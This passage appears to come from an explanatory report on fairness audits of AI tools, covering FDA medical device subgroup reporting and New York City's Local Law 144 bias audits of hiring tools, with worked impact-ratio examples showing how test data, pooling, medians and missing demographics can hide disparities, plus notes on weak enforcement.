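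An outcome-balanced test set could therefore support an application for this kind of software, but it would not show how often an alert is correct in practice. Matching patients on age fits the guidance less well. As with the chest X-ray models, a company that submitted only matched results could leave out most of the gap in the intended-use population.

Public records suggest that many companies have reported little about subgroups. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined public summaries for 130 AI devices that the FDA cleared or approved between 2015 and 2020. Companies reported considering performance in demographic subgroups for only 17 of them. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) found that 3.6% of the documents for 692 devices reported race or ethnicity. Companies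 may have given the FDA results that the public summaries omit. Both studies cover devices that predate the 2025 draft.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have an independent auditor check certain automated hiring and promotion tools each year and to publish a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) normally requires audits to use "historical data", which come from employers' actual use of the tool, and defines all other data as "test data".

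An employer can rely on test data only if there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, a phrase the rule does not define. The published summary must explain why the auditor did not use historical data and how the test data was generated or obtained. The rule does not require the test data to resemble the employer's applicants, so a balanced set would qualify.

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates a selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The impact ratio compares each group with the most selected one:

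impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate.

This is a disparate impact ratio based on predictions, so it depends on the mix of qualified and unqualified people in the data. Suppose a tool advances 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones, whatever their sex. The table shows what an auditor would find with three different sets of applicants.

| Applicants in the audit | Qualified, men and women | Selected, men and women | Impact ratio for women |
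|---|---|---|---|
| The employer's own | 60% and 30% | 56% and 38% | 0.68 |
| Other employers' | 60% and 50% | 56% and 50% | 0.89 |
| Outcome-balanced test data | 45% and 45% | 47% and 47% | 1.00 |

An employer using the tool for the first time could publish either of the last two ratios. Among actual applicants, the tool would select women at 68% of the rate for men.

Switching to historical data doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Once the employer has enough data of its own, it can no longer rely on test data, but it can use an audit that pools applicants from several employers if it contributes its data. Suppose it adds 500 men and 500 women to a pool of 9,500 of each from other employers. The pooled impact ratio is 0.88, which passes the four-fifths rule, while the employer's own ratio is still 0.68. The employer can legally publish the pooled ratio without its own.

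An audit of the employer's own applicants would reveal this disparity, but the required calculations leave out whether applicants were qualified, so the auditor couldn't tell whether it came from unequal error rates or unequal rates of qualification.

### Scores above the median

When a tool gives applicants a score instead of a yes or no, the auditor finds the median score of everyone in the data and calculates the share of each group that scores above it. The impact ratio compares these shares. Because the median is calculated across all groups together, changing only their relative sizes can change the ratio.

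Suppose group A's scores are spread evenly between 40 and 100, and group B's between 20 and 80. If 90% of applicants belong to group A, the median is 68. About 53% of group A and 20% of group B score above it, so the ratio of group B's share to group A's is 0.38. If an auditor instead uses equal numbers from each group, with the same spread of scores, the median falls to 60, the shares become 67% and 33%, and the ratio rises to 0.50.

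Both figures may be far from what applicants experience. If the employer interviews only the top 10% of the original pool, the cut-off is about 93 and nobody from group B gets an interview.

### Small groups and missing data

An auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, though the summary must still give its size and its selection or scoring rate. In DCWP's example, the only selection ratio below 0.8 is 0.79, for Native American women. They make up only 17 of the 2,571 applicants, so an auditor could exclude their ratio. The ratio is also very imprecise, because selecting one more of the 17 would raise it to 0.90.

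The calculations also exclude people whose sex or ethnicity is unknown, and DCWP's example has 250 of them. The tool selected 170 of the 390 known Black applicants, and the ratio of their selection rate to that of White applicants was 0.84. If 60 of the unknown applicants were Black and the tool selected 10 of them, the ratio would drop to 0.77, assuming the rate for White applicants stayed the same.

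In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed 116 audits published between July 2023 and November 2024. They found that missing demographic data could often conceal a breach of the four-fifths rule. They also criticised how some auditors used test data and combined results, and argued that the required measures do not reflect how employers use the tools.

Local Law 144 requires employers to publish their impact ratios but sets no minimum, so a ratio below 0.8 does not itself break the law. The 0.8 threshold, known as the four-fifths rule, comes from separate federal guidelines.

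### Compliance and enforcement

Few employers seem to have published audits. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Some of that software may fall outside the law, which covers a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules other conclusions.

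Employers judge for themselves whether their tools meet this definition. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues that a missing audit doesn't prove a breach. According to Gerchick and colleagues' summary of the study, 96% of the 386 impact ratios in its 13 audit reports were above 0.8. These ratios may not be representative of hiring tools in general, because employers with poor results have a reason to stop using a tool or to decide that the law doesn't cover it.

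New York City has done little to check whether employers comply with Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) "ineffective", citing problems that included poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post.

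Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm alert from November, says that DCWP has more money and staff, a new data analysis division, and a commissioner who has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. More inspections could uncover missing audits, but an employer that publishes only a pooled ratio of 0.88 would still comply with the rule.
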